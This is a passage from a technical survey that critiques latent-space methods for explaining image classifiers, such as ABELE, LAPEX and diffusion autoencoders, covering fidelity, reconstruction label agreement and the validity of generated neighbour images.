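7. Compare $x$ with the exemplars pixel by pixel to make a saliency map, a picture that marks the important areas of the image.

Searching for both labels in step 2 avoids the problem of a Gaussian cloud that hardly reaches the boundary. Step 5 is less satisfactory because it counts broken conditions instead of measuring distance, so a path that requires one coordinate to change by 3 ranks above one that requires two coordinates to change by 0.1 each.

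The discriminator check in step 3 is also weaker than it seems. Guidotti and colleagues describe the 0.5 threshold as separating real exemplars from fake ones, but the discriminator receives only codes, never images. In the standard training scheme, it learns to distinguish draws from the prior $p(z)$ from the codes of real examples, which have some distribution $q(z)$. The best possible discriminator gives the score

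$$\frac{p(z)}{p(z) + q(z)}.$$

A code in a hole in the latent space, where $p(z)$ is 0.2 and $q(z)$ is only 0.02, scores 0.91 and passes, while a code in a region crowded with real codes, where $q(z)$ is 0.3, scores 0.4 and fails. The check is meant to do the opposite. If training makes $q$ match $p$, the score is 0.5 everywhere and the threshold sorts codes almost at random. A real discriminator is not ideal and may still reject codes far from the training data, but Guidotti and colleagues didn't test how well it does so.

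Step 6 uses the tree to select exemplars from the codes. The tree's predictions are sometimes wrong, so the classifier may label an exemplar differently than the rule predicts. One extra classifier query per image would detect this.

The saliency map in step 7 gives each pixel $i$ the value

$$s_i = \operatorname{median}_{e}\,\bigl(x_i - e_i\bigr),$$

where $e$ runs over the exemplars. Yellow marks pixels where the median is close to zero, blue marks content that only $x$ has, and red marks content that only the exemplars have. Guidotti and colleagues conclude that yellow areas must stay as they are for the label to remain the same, while blue and red areas can change freely.

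The conclusion about yellow areas doesn't follow. Suppose a pixel has the value 200 in $x$ and the values 190, 205, 60, 210 and 198 in five exemplars. The differences are 10, −5, 140, −10 and 2, so the median is 2 and the pixel turns yellow. Yet the exemplar with the value 60 keeps the label. The map shows where images of this class usually resemble $x$, not where a change would alter the label. It also subtracts decoded images from an original one, so any detail the autoencoder loses shows up as a difference.

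The images are easier to interpret. For a digit labelled 9, the exemplars include shapes that look very much like a 4 but still have a closed loop at the top. A counter-exemplar with a gap there gets the label 4, and one whose lower part is too thin gets the label 7. Zeng and colleagues also identified the open top as a distinguishing feature, using a different autoencoder and classifier and no surrogate. In the clothing images, a boot with a poorly defined neck gets the label "sneaker".

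### ABELE's tests

Guidotti and colleagues explained two classifiers per dataset, a neural network and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The networks were more accurate, especially on CIFAR-10, where the network got 92% of test images right and the forest 46%. The main measure was fidelity, the share of the $m$ neighbours for which the tree and the classifier agree:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,T(z_i) = f(D(z_i))\,\bigr].$$

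For random forests, ABELE had higher fidelity than LIME on all three datasets. For neural networks, LIME's fidelity was slightly higher on average, but ABELE's varied much less between images. Guidotti and colleagues concluded that ABELE's surrogate was more faithful. The short version of their paper, *Explaining Image Classifiers Generating Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars from Latent Representations* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020), interprets the mixed result better because it reports it without drawing that conclusion.

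Even the mixed result is hard to interpret, because each surrogate was tested on its own method's neighbours. LIME's linear model predicted labels for partly masked images, and ABELE's tree predicted them for decoded images. Testing both on the same neighbours wouldn't solve this. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues point out in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* that it makes no sense to judge one method's surrogate on a sample that another method generated, so there is no single measure of fidelity. The scores also depend on the mix of labels. If 90% of the neighbours share a label, a tree that always predicts that label scores 90%.

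More seriously, fidelity can't reveal that the neighbours are wrong. It compares the simple model with the classifier on the decoder's images, so an error in the decoder affects both. Suppose the decoder thickens the strokes of a 4 whenever it closes the gap at the top, and the classifier reacts only to thickness. A tree that predicts the label from the gap coordinate then has a fidelity of 100%. The user concludes that the gap matters, although closing it with a thin stroke wouldn't change the label.

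To test the exemplars, Guidotti and colleagues gave unseen images the label of the most similar exemplar or counter-exemplar. With one to four images, this was more accurate than using real images chosen by two standard selection methods, but with more images, one of those methods, MMD, did better. The experiment isn't a good substitute for a test with people, which they hadn't been able to run. It measures whether a few images represent the true classes, and an exemplar can be typical of a 9 without showing why the classifier chose 9.

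Guidotti and colleagues tested the saliency maps by masking the pixels with the lowest values and checking whether the label stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, ABELE's maps did best whether the mask was black, grey or white. On MNIST, they did well with grey and white but badly with black. By the published formula, the pixels masked last are those much brighter in $x$ than in the exemplars. The maps show these pixels in blue, the colour for pixels that Guidotti and colleagues regard as free to change, so the test contradicts the colour code.

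Another test measured stability. Guidotti and colleagues added random noise to an image and computed the largest ratio

$$\frac{\lVert s' - s\rVert}{\lVert x' - x\rVert},$$

where $x'$ is a noisy copy and $s'$ its saliency map. Lower is better. The averages for the neural networks were:

| Dataset | ABELE | LIME | Plain gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.380 | 1.485 | 0.393 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.455 | 1.616 | 0.415 |
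| CIFAR-10 | 0.575 | 1.898 | 0.468 |

ABELE was far more stable than LIME, but no better overall than a plain gradient map, which marks the pixels to which the classifier's output is most sensitive. Guidotti and colleagues attribute the stability to the autoencoder, which tends to remove noise. But if the autoencoder removed the noise completely and the exemplars stayed the same, $s' - s$ would equal $x' - x$ and the ratio would be 1. Scores well below 1 suggest that the maps were on a different scale from the images. Halving every value in a map halves its score, so part of the gap between methods may come from scaling.

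### Linear surrogates on pixels

Other methods replace the latent tree with a linear model of the pixels, whose weights directly form a saliency map. *DeepVID* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2019) generates neighbours with a VAE and uses knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". The outputs are usually probabilities, which contain more information than labels. A neighbour with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 gets the same label as one with 0.99 and 0.01, but only the first is close to the boundary. Wang and colleagues used a student simple enough to visualise, such as a linear model, and tried the system in case studies with deep learning experts.

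Hua, Ge and Zhang (2024), in *Interpret the Predictions of Deep Networks via Re-Label Distillation*, applied a similar idea to ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, a VAE with 500 latent dimensions generates 1,000 neighbours. A neighbour $x_i$ gets the new label $y_i = 1$ if the classifier assigns it to the same class as the original, and $y_i = 0$ otherwise, so the student has only two classes to separate. Training minimises

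$$\sum_{i} 0.7\,\lVert P_S(x_i) - P_T(x_i)\rVert_2 + 0.3\,\lVert f_S(x_i) - y_i\rVert_1,$$

where $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the probabilities of student and teacher, and $f_S$ is the student's prediction.

The student has far more weights than the neighbours can determine. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, each with its own weight, and there are only 1,000 examples. Recall the three-pixel classifier that outputs "A" when $x_1 + 5x_3 > 1$, with a decoder that always makes the third pixel a fifth as bright as the second. On the decoder's images, a linear student is perfect with any weights that satisfy

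$$w_1 = 1, \qquad w_2 + \tfrac{1}{5}w_3 = 1.$$

If the simple model's weights start at zero and are trained by gradient descent, every update is a combination of training images, so $w_3$ stays at a fifth of $w_2$. The finished map gives the pixel that the classifier ignores five times as much weight as the pixel it uses.

Hua and colleagues also tested their maps on real photographs, which avoids the circularity of fidelity. The deletion score is the classifier's average probability for the original class as pixels are removed from the photograph, most important first. A low score means that the map identifies pixels the classifier relies on. The maps scored 0.063 on ResNet50 and 0.051 on VGG16, two standard networks, compared with 0.122 and 0.101 for LIME. The best competitor, FGVis, scored 0.064 on both. In the reverse test, which inserts the most important pixels first, the maps did clearly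 better than the other methods on VGG16 but slightly worse than a method called RISE on ResNet50. These results are better grounds for trusting the maps than agreement with the VAE's neighbours would be, although photographs with missing pixels are also unlike the images the classifier was trained on.

Hua and colleagues say that the clarity of the generated images isn't their focus. That is reasonable if the images are only used to train a student, but it also means that nobody checks for bad ones.

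### A test with a known answer

Vlassopoulos and colleagues argue that an explanation should depend only on the decision boundary. Someone who was refused a mortgage wants to know what would have changed the decision, not what would have lowered their estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61. Their method, which handles classifiers with two classes, samples around a boundary point instead of around $x$:

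1. Find the training examples of the other class whose codes are closest to $z_0$. Run a binary search along the line from $z_0$ to each of them, and keep the nearest crossing, $z_b$.
2. For each attribute that the user cares about, such as "smiling", take a set of images labelled for that attribute and train a logistic regression to predict it from their codes. Its coefficients $\theta_j$ point in the direction in which attribute $j$ becomes more probable.
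3. Generate codes as random mixtures of the points $z_b \pm \alpha\,\theta_j$, where $\alpha$ grows with the distance between $z_0$ and $z_b$. Decode them and query $f$.
4. Fit a linear surrogate that predicts the label from the attributes of each code.

Centring the sample on the boundary puts about half the neighbours on each side. The surrogate's weights refer to named attributes, so a user can understand them more easily than a rule about latent dimension 3. But someone has to label images for every attribute, and the surrogate can only use attributes that have been labelled.

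To check the weights against a known answer, Vlassopoulos and colleagues wrote a program that draws flowers from five parameters: petal length ($PL$), petal width ($PW$), sepal length ($SL$), sepal width ($SW$) and colour ($C$). A flower belongs to class A if

$$0.33(PL + PW + C) < 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.33(PL + PW + SL) > 0.4,$$

and to class B otherwise. A neural network trained on 4,000 such images classified 98.75% of the test images correctly, so on flowers of this kind its boundary must lie close to the two planes. Sepal width has no effect on the class, and a good explanation should give it no weight.

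They compared the surrogate's weights with the true coefficients by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights have the same proportions. The competitors were a variant of LIME adapted to use the same attributes, a contrastive method called CEM-MAF, and a single linear model fitted to the whole dataset. The averages over 50 test images were:

| Method | Similarity to the nearer plane | Similarity to the better-matching plane | Latent distance to the boundary along the explanation |
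|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary sampling | 0.858 | 0.925 | 0.6 |
| LIME variant | 0.570 | 0.719 | 1.0 |
| CEM-MAF | 0.458 | 0.640 | 1.0 |
| Global linear model | 0.403 | 0.454 | 1.8 |

The better-matching plane is a fairer standard than the nearer one, because crossing the nearer plane doesn't always change the class. For example, a flower that fails both conditions stays in class B if it changes to meet only one of them.

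This is much stronger evidence than a fidelity score, and it also shows that high fidelity doesn't guarantee accurate weights. The surrogate agreed with the classifier on 97% of its neighbours, yet the angle between the estimated and true weights was about 22 degrees (a cosine of 0.925). The conditions were also favourable, because the images vary in only five ways and Vlassopoulos and colleagues explained only images whose label stayed the same after reconstruction. At first, only 74% of the test images met that condition. Training the VAE to preserve the classifier's probabilities as well raised the figure to 90%.

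Vlassopoulos and colleagues trained a network to pick out smiling women in photographs of celebrities. Both the boundary method and the LIME variant gave weight to gender and smiling, as they should, but also to open mouths and blurred images. A saliency map couldn't have revealed the effect of blur, because blur isn't located in any particular pixels. The finding about open mouths is less certain. People often open their mouths when they smile, so the latent direction for "open mouth" may also add a smile. Vlassopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this kind of entanglement. The effect of blur is easy to check by blurring the original photograph and querying the classifier again.

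### From digits to skin lesions

In *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling*, Metta, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) adapted ABELE to a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into eight diagnoses, including melanoma. They used 25,331 labelled images from a 2019 competition of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration.

The ordinary adversarial autoencoder failed on these images because of mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of output whatever its input. Metta and colleagues made several changes:

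- **Growing in stages.** Training began with images of 7 by 7 pixels and doubled their width and height five times, up to 224 by 224. The networks gained a block of layers at each stage, so they learned the overall structure before the details.
- **Noise.** The autoencoder had to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones, which kept it from simply copying its input. The discriminator's inputs also received noise.
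- **Comparing whole batches.** The discriminator could see how similar the examples in a batch were to one another and reject a batch with too little variety.
- **More latent dimensions.** They used 256, because smaller latent spaces gave blurry images with too little variety.

They also enlarged the training set with altered copies of its images, because some diagnoses were rare. After these changes, the autoencoder generated varied, good-quality images of lesions.

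The larger latent space makes the decision tree much less reliable. Deep in a tree, a split may have to separate only ten neighbours, five with each label. A latent dimension that has nothing to do with the label separates them perfectly by chance with probability $2/\binom{10}{5} = 1/126$. With 256 independent dimensions of this kind, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{126}\right)^{256} \approx 87\%.$$

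It is about 3% with the four dimensions that ABELE used for MNIST. Images this complex need many latent dimensions to look realistic, but a tree fitted to a small neighbourhood needs few.

The rule for one mole had six conditions, including that dimension 7 is above −1.01 and dimension 99 is at most 0.07. Under the counter-rule, the label changes to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, if dimension 7 falls to −1.01 or below. Metta and colleagues acknowledge that such rules mean nothing to a user and keep them for internal use. The interface shows the original image with its label, a saliency map, four exemplars and one counter-exemplar.

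The classifier also did much worse outside its own validation data. Its balanced accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly averaged over the diagnoses, was 0.838 on validation images and 0.488 on the competition's official test set. Metta and colleagues suggest that the test set's additional category for unknown lesions, absent from the training data, may have contributed. Recognising none of those lesions would by itself lower the average over nine categories only to $0.838 \times 8/9 = 0.745$. The rest of the drop must come from the eight diagnoses the classifier was trained on, for which it recognised an average of at most 55% of the images per diagnosis. An explanation can therefore be faithful to this classifier and still support a wrong diagnosis.

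Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics*, developed the interface further and surveyed its users. In another example, they describe a lesion labelled basal cell carcinoma. Only 24% of its generated neighbours had that label, while 34% were labelled an ordinary mole. A doctor would probably want to know this, but the interface showed four exemplars that all shared the original label. The counter-exemplar was labelled a vascular lesion, the least common label in the neighbourhood, at 14%.

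Metta and colleagues describe the counter-exemplar as the image with a different label that is closest to the original in latent space and gets a high probability for its new class. These aims conflict because the closest image with a different label usually lies just past the boundary, where the classifier is least certain. The paper gives no weighting between the two aims. Neither requires a decision tree, since a program could choose the image directly from the labelled neighbours.

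## When the reconstruction differs from the input

All the displays and surrogates so far show how the classifier behaves around the reconstruction $D(E(x))$, but the user wants an explanation for $x$ itself. If the classifier gives the two images different labels, the method explains the wrong decision. For example, an autoencoder trained mostly on ordinary digits may turn the 4 that Zeng and colleagues' classifier misread as a 9 into a tidier 4, which the classifier may label correctly. The user then sees a 4 among other 4s, with no sign of the error. Zeng and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

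### Errors in pixels

Guidotti and colleagues did publish reconstruction errors for the autoencoders behind ABELE. They used the root mean square error, or RMSE, which is the square root of the average squared difference between original and reconstructed pixel values:

| Dataset | Latent dimensions | RMSE, training images | RMSE, test images | Equivalent number of completely wrong pixels (test) |
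|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 39.80 | 43.64 | 23 of 784 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8 | 27.41 | 30.15 | 11 of 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 20.26 | 45.12 | 32 of 1,024 |

The last column expresses the error as the number of pixels flipped between black and white in an otherwise perfect image. The actual error is spread out as blur, but the conversion gives a sense of its size. A stroke four pixels long and two pixels thick, 8 pixels in total, could close the gap at the top of a 4. The average error on MNIST is equivalent to 23 pixels.

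On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's test error is more than twice its training error, so it had largely memorised its training images. Guidotti and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 80% of the dataset's test images, only 8,000 for CIFAR-10, and kept the rest for evaluating explanations. More images would probably have narrowed the gap, but 16 numbers can't hold all the detail in 3,072 colour values.

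These errors don't tell us whether the label survives. Suppose the classifier is roughly linear near $x$, with a score $w \cdot x$ that determines the label. A reconstruction error $\delta = D(E(x)) - x$ changes the score by

$$w \cdot \delta = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the error and the direction that leads straight to the boundary. The RMSE determines only $\lVert\delta\rVert$. As with random pixel changes, typically only about $1/28$ of a random error acts in that direction, so an error that points straight at the boundary has 28 times the effect at the same RMSE. An autoencoder's errors aren't random, either. It tends to lose thin, faint or unusual details, and a classifier may depend on exactly those.

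Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains*, give an example of such a selective loss. They passed 1,000 chest X-rays through the VAE of the image generator Stable Diffusion without retraining it. The structural similarity between originals and reconstructions averaged 0.93, and a radiologist who compared 100 pairs rated the reconstructions 4.5 out of 5 on average.

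They then ran a classifier for twelve medical findings on both versions and computed the AUC, the probability that an image with the finding gets a higher score than an image without it. The AUC changed by 0.004 or less for nine findings. It fell from 0.766 to 0.728 for lung lesions, from 0.811 to 0.791 for a collapsed lung, and from 0.753 to 0.739 for pneumonia. Chance may explain part of these drops, since only 77 of the images showed a lung lesion and 30 a collapsed lung. Still, a single similarity score for the whole image couldn't have shown that the AUC fell more for some findings than for others. The VAE also scrambled the small text annotations on almost all the X-rays, which might affect a classifier even though a radiologist would ignore them.

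### Label agreement

A more direct test is to give the classifier both images and compare its answers. Label agreement is the share of $N$ inputs that keep their label:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(D(E(x_i))) = f(x_i)\bigr].$$

*Dueling Decoders* (2019) uses a similar measure called semantic reconstruction accuracy, which is the accuracy of a classifier on reconstructed images. It compares the classifier's prediction with the true label, which makes it unsuitable for explaining errors. If the misread 4 is reconstructed as an image that the classifier labels 4, this counts as a failure under label agreement but a success under semantic reconstruction accuracy, even though the classifier no longer makes the error that needed explaining.

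The 74% that Vlassopoulos and colleagues first got for their artificial flowers is a label agreement, and a low one for such simple images.

High average label agreement between originals and reconstructions does not guarantee that rare labels are preserved, because they contribute little to the average. The accuracy and F1 scores that Chambon and colleagues published imply that their classifier reported a lung lesion in 10 of the 1,000 originals and 8 of the reconstructions. Only one of these 18 reports was correct, and it was for an original. Even if the classifier never reported a lesion in both an original and its reconstruction, label agreement for this finding would be 98.2%.

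The average also hides what happens near the boundary. Suppose the boundary near $x$ is flat and lies at distance $m$, now measured in the input space, and that reconstruction moves $x$ towards or away from it by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. As with the Gaussian clouds of latent points, the label then flips with probability

$$\Phi(-m/s).$$

An input at distance $3s$ changes its label about once in 740 cases, and an input at distance $s/2$ almost one time in three.

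Zeng and colleagues' classifier misclassifies about 590 of the 10,000 test digits. Misclassified digits often lie close to the boundary, so suppose that these are at distance $s/2$ from it and all the others are at $3s$. Reconstruction would then change the labels of 182 misclassified digits and 13 correctly classified ones. The input and its reconstruction would have the same label for 98% of the test digits, but 31% of the errors that an engineer might want to explain would have a different label in the picture.

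### When the shift has a direction

The formula assumes that reconstruction is as likely to move an input towards the boundary as away from it. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) found otherwise in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*. Their method explains chest X-ray classifiers by moving an image's code along the classifier's gradient and showing the decoded images as a short video. They checked the autoencoder by comparing three classifiers' predictions before and after reconstruction, using 500 images for each combination of classifier, finding and true label.

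Predictions fell after reconstruction by an average of 0.12 for images that showed the finding and by 0.04 for images that didn't. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder removes some of the features that cause high predictions. For one classifier, whose decision threshold was 0.5, the average prediction for X-rays with an enlarged heart fell from 0.53 to 0.40. The averages for fluid around the lungs and for a mass also fell below the threshold. The effect depends on the classifier, and for another, predictions for images without the finding rose by 0.04 to 0.08.

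If reconstruction moves every input by an average of $b$ towards the boundary, with the same random spread $s$ as before, the probability of a flip becomes $\Phi((b-m)/s)$. A negative $b$ means a shift away from the boundary. With a shift as large as the spread, the results are:

| Distance $m$ | No systematic shift | Shift of $s$ towards the boundary | Shift of $s$ away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
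| $0.5s$ | 31% | 69% | 6.7% |
| $s$ | 16% | 50% | 2.3% |
| $2s$ | 2.3% | 16% | 0.1% |
| $3s$ | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.003% |

Misclassified inputs may well be in the middle column, because autoencoders tend to make unusual examples more typical, and a more typical 4 is usually easier to recognise.

Checking whether a particular input is affected takes one extra query, so every display should show the original and its reconstruction side by side with both labels. If the classifier returns probabilities, those are worth comparing too. For example, if $x$ lies 0.5 units from the boundary and its reconstruction lies 2 units away on the same side, the labels match, but $x$ appears four times as far from the boundary as it is.

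### Choosing among autoencoders

Vanbrabant and colleagues take label agreement into account when they choose an autoencoder for LAPEX. They train a set of VAEs on the classifier's training data, with different numbers of latent dimensions and different values of $\beta$, and compare them on six measures:

- Reconstruction loss measures how much the images change.
- The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares the originals and the reconstructions as two collections. A standard network computes features for every image, and with means $\mu, \tilde\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma, \tilde\Sigma$ of these features, the distance is $\lVert\mu-\tilde\mu\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma+\tilde\Sigma-2(\Sigma\tilde\Sigma)^{1/2}\bigr)$.
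- Task accuracy is the classifier's accuracy with respect to the true labels.
- "Fidelity accuracy" is their name for label agreement.
- ShapGAP compares the pixels' Shapley values before and after reconstruction. It can detect a reconstruction that keeps its label for different reasons.
- Random triplet accuracy takes three examples at a time and checks whether the one closer to the first in the classifier's scores is also the closer one in the latent space. Guessing would give 50%.

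FID does not measure whether an input and its reconstruction have the same label. If an autoencoder turned every 4 into a realistic 9 and every 9 into a realistic 4, the collections of inputs and reconstructions could look almost the same, giving a low FID.

To weigh the measures, Vanbrabant and colleagues look at the Pareto front, the models that no other model matches or beats on every measure. From these they pick the one that best matches the classifier without sacrificing reconstruction quality. With six measures, the front excludes few candidates. If the measures were unrelated, about 16 of 20 models would be on it. The measures overlap, so the real number is probably lower, but the choice still depends mostly on the developer's judgement.

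Vanbrabant and colleagues don't report the label agreement of their models. Their MNIST model had only two latent dimensions and a $\beta$ of 16. Both choices make the displays easier to read but tend to worsen reconstruction.

Maximising label agreement alone would be a mistake as well. An autoencoder with 784 latent dimensions could copy each pixel unchanged and reach 100% agreement, but sampling around its codes would only add noise to the image. Cohen and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. Larger codes made their autoencoder's X-ray reconstructions more accurate, but the explanations became spotty changes that seemed unrelated to the disease. With smaller codes, the heart grew and shrank smoothly, but with very small ones the ribs disappeared. They chose a code of 4,608 numbers, largely by looking at the results. *A Pitfall of Unsupervised Pre-Training* (2017) reports a related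 problem, in which some encoders with very low reconstruction error produced features on which a classifier did badly.

### Bringing the reconstruction closer

Training the autoencoder on the right kind of image can fix some reconstruction errors. *DocVCE* (2025), which explains classifiers of scanned documents, describes an autoencoder that sometimes added coloured artefacts to grey-scale pages. The remedy was to fine-tune an autoencoder to avoid them.

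Another option is to penalise the autoencoder during training when its reconstruction changes the classifier's output, which is how Vlassopoulos and colleagues raised their figure to 90%. The decoder may then learn to add faint patterns that produce the right label without restoring the lost feature. DeepDIG uses a similar penalty to turn images into near-copies that the classifier assigns to a different class, which shows that this can happen. High label agreement is therefore weaker evidence after such training than without it.

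It is also possible to improve the code for one input without retraining anything. An encoder has to serve every input with the same weights, so its code is rarely the best one for a particular $x$. Starting from $E(x)$, a search can look for

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert x - D(z)\rVert^2.$$

The search can't restore anything the decoder can't produce. The three-pixel classifier described earlier outputs "A" when $x_1 + 5x_3 > 1$, and the decoder always makes the third pixel black. The input $(0.5, 0.5, 0.2)$ scores 1.5 and gets the label "A". The closest image the decoder can make is $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, which scores 0.5 and gets the label "B". Requiring the label "A" would lead the search to an image like $(1.01, 0.5, 0)$, which has the right label only because its first pixel is brighter.

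Adding the lost detail back to every neighbour solves this particular problem:

$$x_i = D(z_i) + \bigl(x - D(z_0)\bigr).$$

When $z_i = z_0$, the formula returns exactly $x$, so the centre of the picture always has the label the classifier gives $x$. In the three-pixel example, every neighbour now has a third pixel of 0.2, and the boundary appears where the first pixel is 0. This boundary is correct for images whose third pixel is 0.2, but the picture still doesn't show that the third pixel affects the label.

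*Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) builds the same idea into training for electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Its decoder produces a change to the input instead of a whole new recording:

$$x_{\mathrm{CF}} = x + D\bigl(E(x), y_M, y_T\bigr),$$

where $y_M$ is the classifier's current prediction and $y_T$ the desired one. One term of the training objective keeps the changes sparse, and another keeps the results close to real recordings of the target class.

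Without such training, the added detail fits only the original image. Suppose a pixel is 200 in $x$, 120 in the reconstruction, and 0 in a decoded neighbour where the stroke has moved elsewhere. The formula adds the difference of 80 to 0, which leaves a grey trace of the old stroke. Fading out the added detail as $z_i$ moves away from $z_0$ would remove the trace, but the fading itself might then change a label.

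Diffusion autoencoders store the detail in a second code. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. In a diffusion autoencoder, an encoder first compresses the image into a short semantic code. Running the steps in reverse then turns the image into a noise pattern $x_T$, which is as large as the image and holds the detail that the semantic code lacks. The decoder reconstructs the image from both codes. *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder* (Atad, Schinz and colleagues, 2024) compares this design with StyleGAN2 and the E4E encoder on scans of vertebrae, some fractured.

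Reconstruction error was 0.040 for the diffusion autoencoder and 0.098 for StyleGAN2, measured with LPIPS, a distance based on the features that a neural network extracts from the images. The StyleGAN2 reconstructions looked much like the originals overall, but the cavity left by a fracture, which was the evidence for the diagnosis, had mostly disappeared. A support vector machine also detected fractures better from the diffusion autoencoder's semantic codes, with an AUC of 0.93, than from the StyleGAN2 codes, with an AUC of 0.74.

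Atad and colleagues didn't measure label agreement, because their classifier takes the semantic code, not the decoded image, as its input. To create a variation, they change the semantic code and keep $x_T$ fixed. Any evidence for the old class in $x_T$ may therefore carry over to the new image, which is a drawback when a separate classifier labels that image. The design is also slow. They used 250 steps to encode an image and 100 to decode one, so decoding 200 neighbours would take 20,000 steps, while a VAE would need 200 decoder passes.

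## Whether generated neighbours are valid examples

Even when a reconstruction keeps the original image's label, its neighbours in latent space may not be useful. A nearby point may decode to an image nobody can recognise, or to a clear example of another class. The labels alone aren't enough to detect this, because a digit classifier assigns one of ten labels to every image, including images that aren't digits.

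Suppose three neighbours of a 4 all get the label 9. In the first, the gap at the top has closed and anyone would read the digit as a 9. The classifier is right, and its boundary lies roughly where a person would put it. The second is still plainly a 4, so the classifier is wrong, and an engineer would want to see the image. The third is a smudge with no correct label, so we learn little from the classifier's answer. Zeng and colleagues' display would show all three in orange.

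Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define an input as valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the classifier's domain. By this definition, the 9 and the 4 are valid and the smudge isn't. Only the 4 preserves its label, since people still see the class it started from. A valid input doesn't have to be realistic. For example, a heavily edited photograph of a dog may look fake but still be recognisable as a dog.

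### What people see in the images

Riccio and Tonella compared five programs that alter an image until a classifier mislabels it. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, and DeepJanus moves the outlines of a digit. The other two use generative models and are closest to latent sampling. Sinvad changes one latent coordinate at a time, while Feature Perturbations changes the output of the generator's early layers. Each program made 100 images from 5s in MNIST and 100 from 5s in SVHN, and all except DeepJanus made 20 from ImageNet pizzas. Two people judged each image, 220 people in all, choosing a class or rejecting the image as outside the domain. Validity is the share they accepted, and label preservation the share of valid images in which they still saw a 5 or a pizza:

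| Program | Validity: MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet | Label preservation: MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 77% | 90% | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 96% | 100% | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 90% | 60% | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 81% | 100% | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 61% | – | 93% | 9% | – |

On digits, the generative programs mostly produced valid images but often changed the class. People recognised 67 of Sinvad's house numbers as digits but saw a 5 in only about six of them, so counting all 67 as classifier errors would be wrong in most cases. As with Mimicry's images, a real change of class is a problem in a picture of the boundary only if the viewer takes every change of label for an error.

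The validity figures are somewhat inflated because Riccio and Tonella dropped every image on which the two judges disagreed. This removed 10 of Sinvad's 20 pizza images, so its 60% validity means 6 of the remaining 10. People can hardly label a disputed image with confidence, so 6 out of 20, or 30%, seems a fairer figure. Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad did badly because it lets values inside the generator go outside their range in training, which Feature Perturbations prevents.

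### Why automatic checks miss the bad images

Looking at every neighbour takes time, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic checks, SelfOracle and DAIV. Both use a VAE, which tends to reconstruct images well if they resemble its training data and badly otherwise. SelfOracle rejects an image if its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold that only 0.01% of training images should exceed. DAIV uses a similar score, with the threshold that best separates the training data from an unrelated dataset, such as MNIST from Fashion-MNIST.

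The checks agreed with people 78% of the time on average, which Riccio and Tonella consider a good match. But because most of the images were valid, a rule that accepted everything would have averaged 88%. More worryingly, both checks accepted all 26 images from the two generative programs that people had judged invalid. DAIV also rejected 65 of the 75 valid MNIST images from DeepXplore, often because the background wasn't completely black.

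Riccio and Tonella explain that the checks respond to low-level features, not to whether those features form a meaningful object. The VAE for ImageNet had learned such varied features that it could reconstruct almost anything. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor check on a decoder's images, which are built from the same features. ABELE's discriminator doesn't solve the problem either, because it receives only the latent codes.

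A classifier's uncertainty cannot replace human judgement of generated images. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to generate digits on which one classifier was undecided or two classifiers disagreed. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people, about six for each of 19,943 images. People were nearly unanimous on about half the images. The rank correlation between one classifier's uncertainty and people's disagreement was only 0.08, but it rose to 0.74 after the researchers retrained the classifier on human answers.

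They also built a more promising validity check by asking people whether each generated image was a digit and training a network to predict the share who said yes. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the actual shares. A network like this could filter smudges out of any display of digits, whatever the classifier. But training it took 138,000 human judgements, and it can't detect when a 4 has become a 9.

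Other checks compare the altered image with the original. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) combined 13 similarity measures and asked a person to label the pairs their program was unsure about. This method averaged 97% accuracy, but the test images were altered photographs, such as pictures of power-grid equipment with artificial snow. Similarity to the original is a sensible test for added snow but less suitable for latent neighbours, which are supposed to change shape.

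*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) tests label preservation more directly, using a detector that checks each generated photograph for the original object. The detector's results matched human judgements on 521 of 699 images (75%). It rejected 99 images that still contained the object and accepted 79 that didn't.

When a display shows a few dozen neighbours, the viewer is the best check, as long as the program lets them mark images as invalid. Surrogate models are more of a problem because nobody looks at the hundreds of neighbours they are fitted to. But people could rate 50 random neighbours to estimate the invalid share to within about 14 percentage points. The raters should have a middle option, like "partly class" in *CNS-Bench* (2025), since many images near the boundary are neither clear examples nor smudges.

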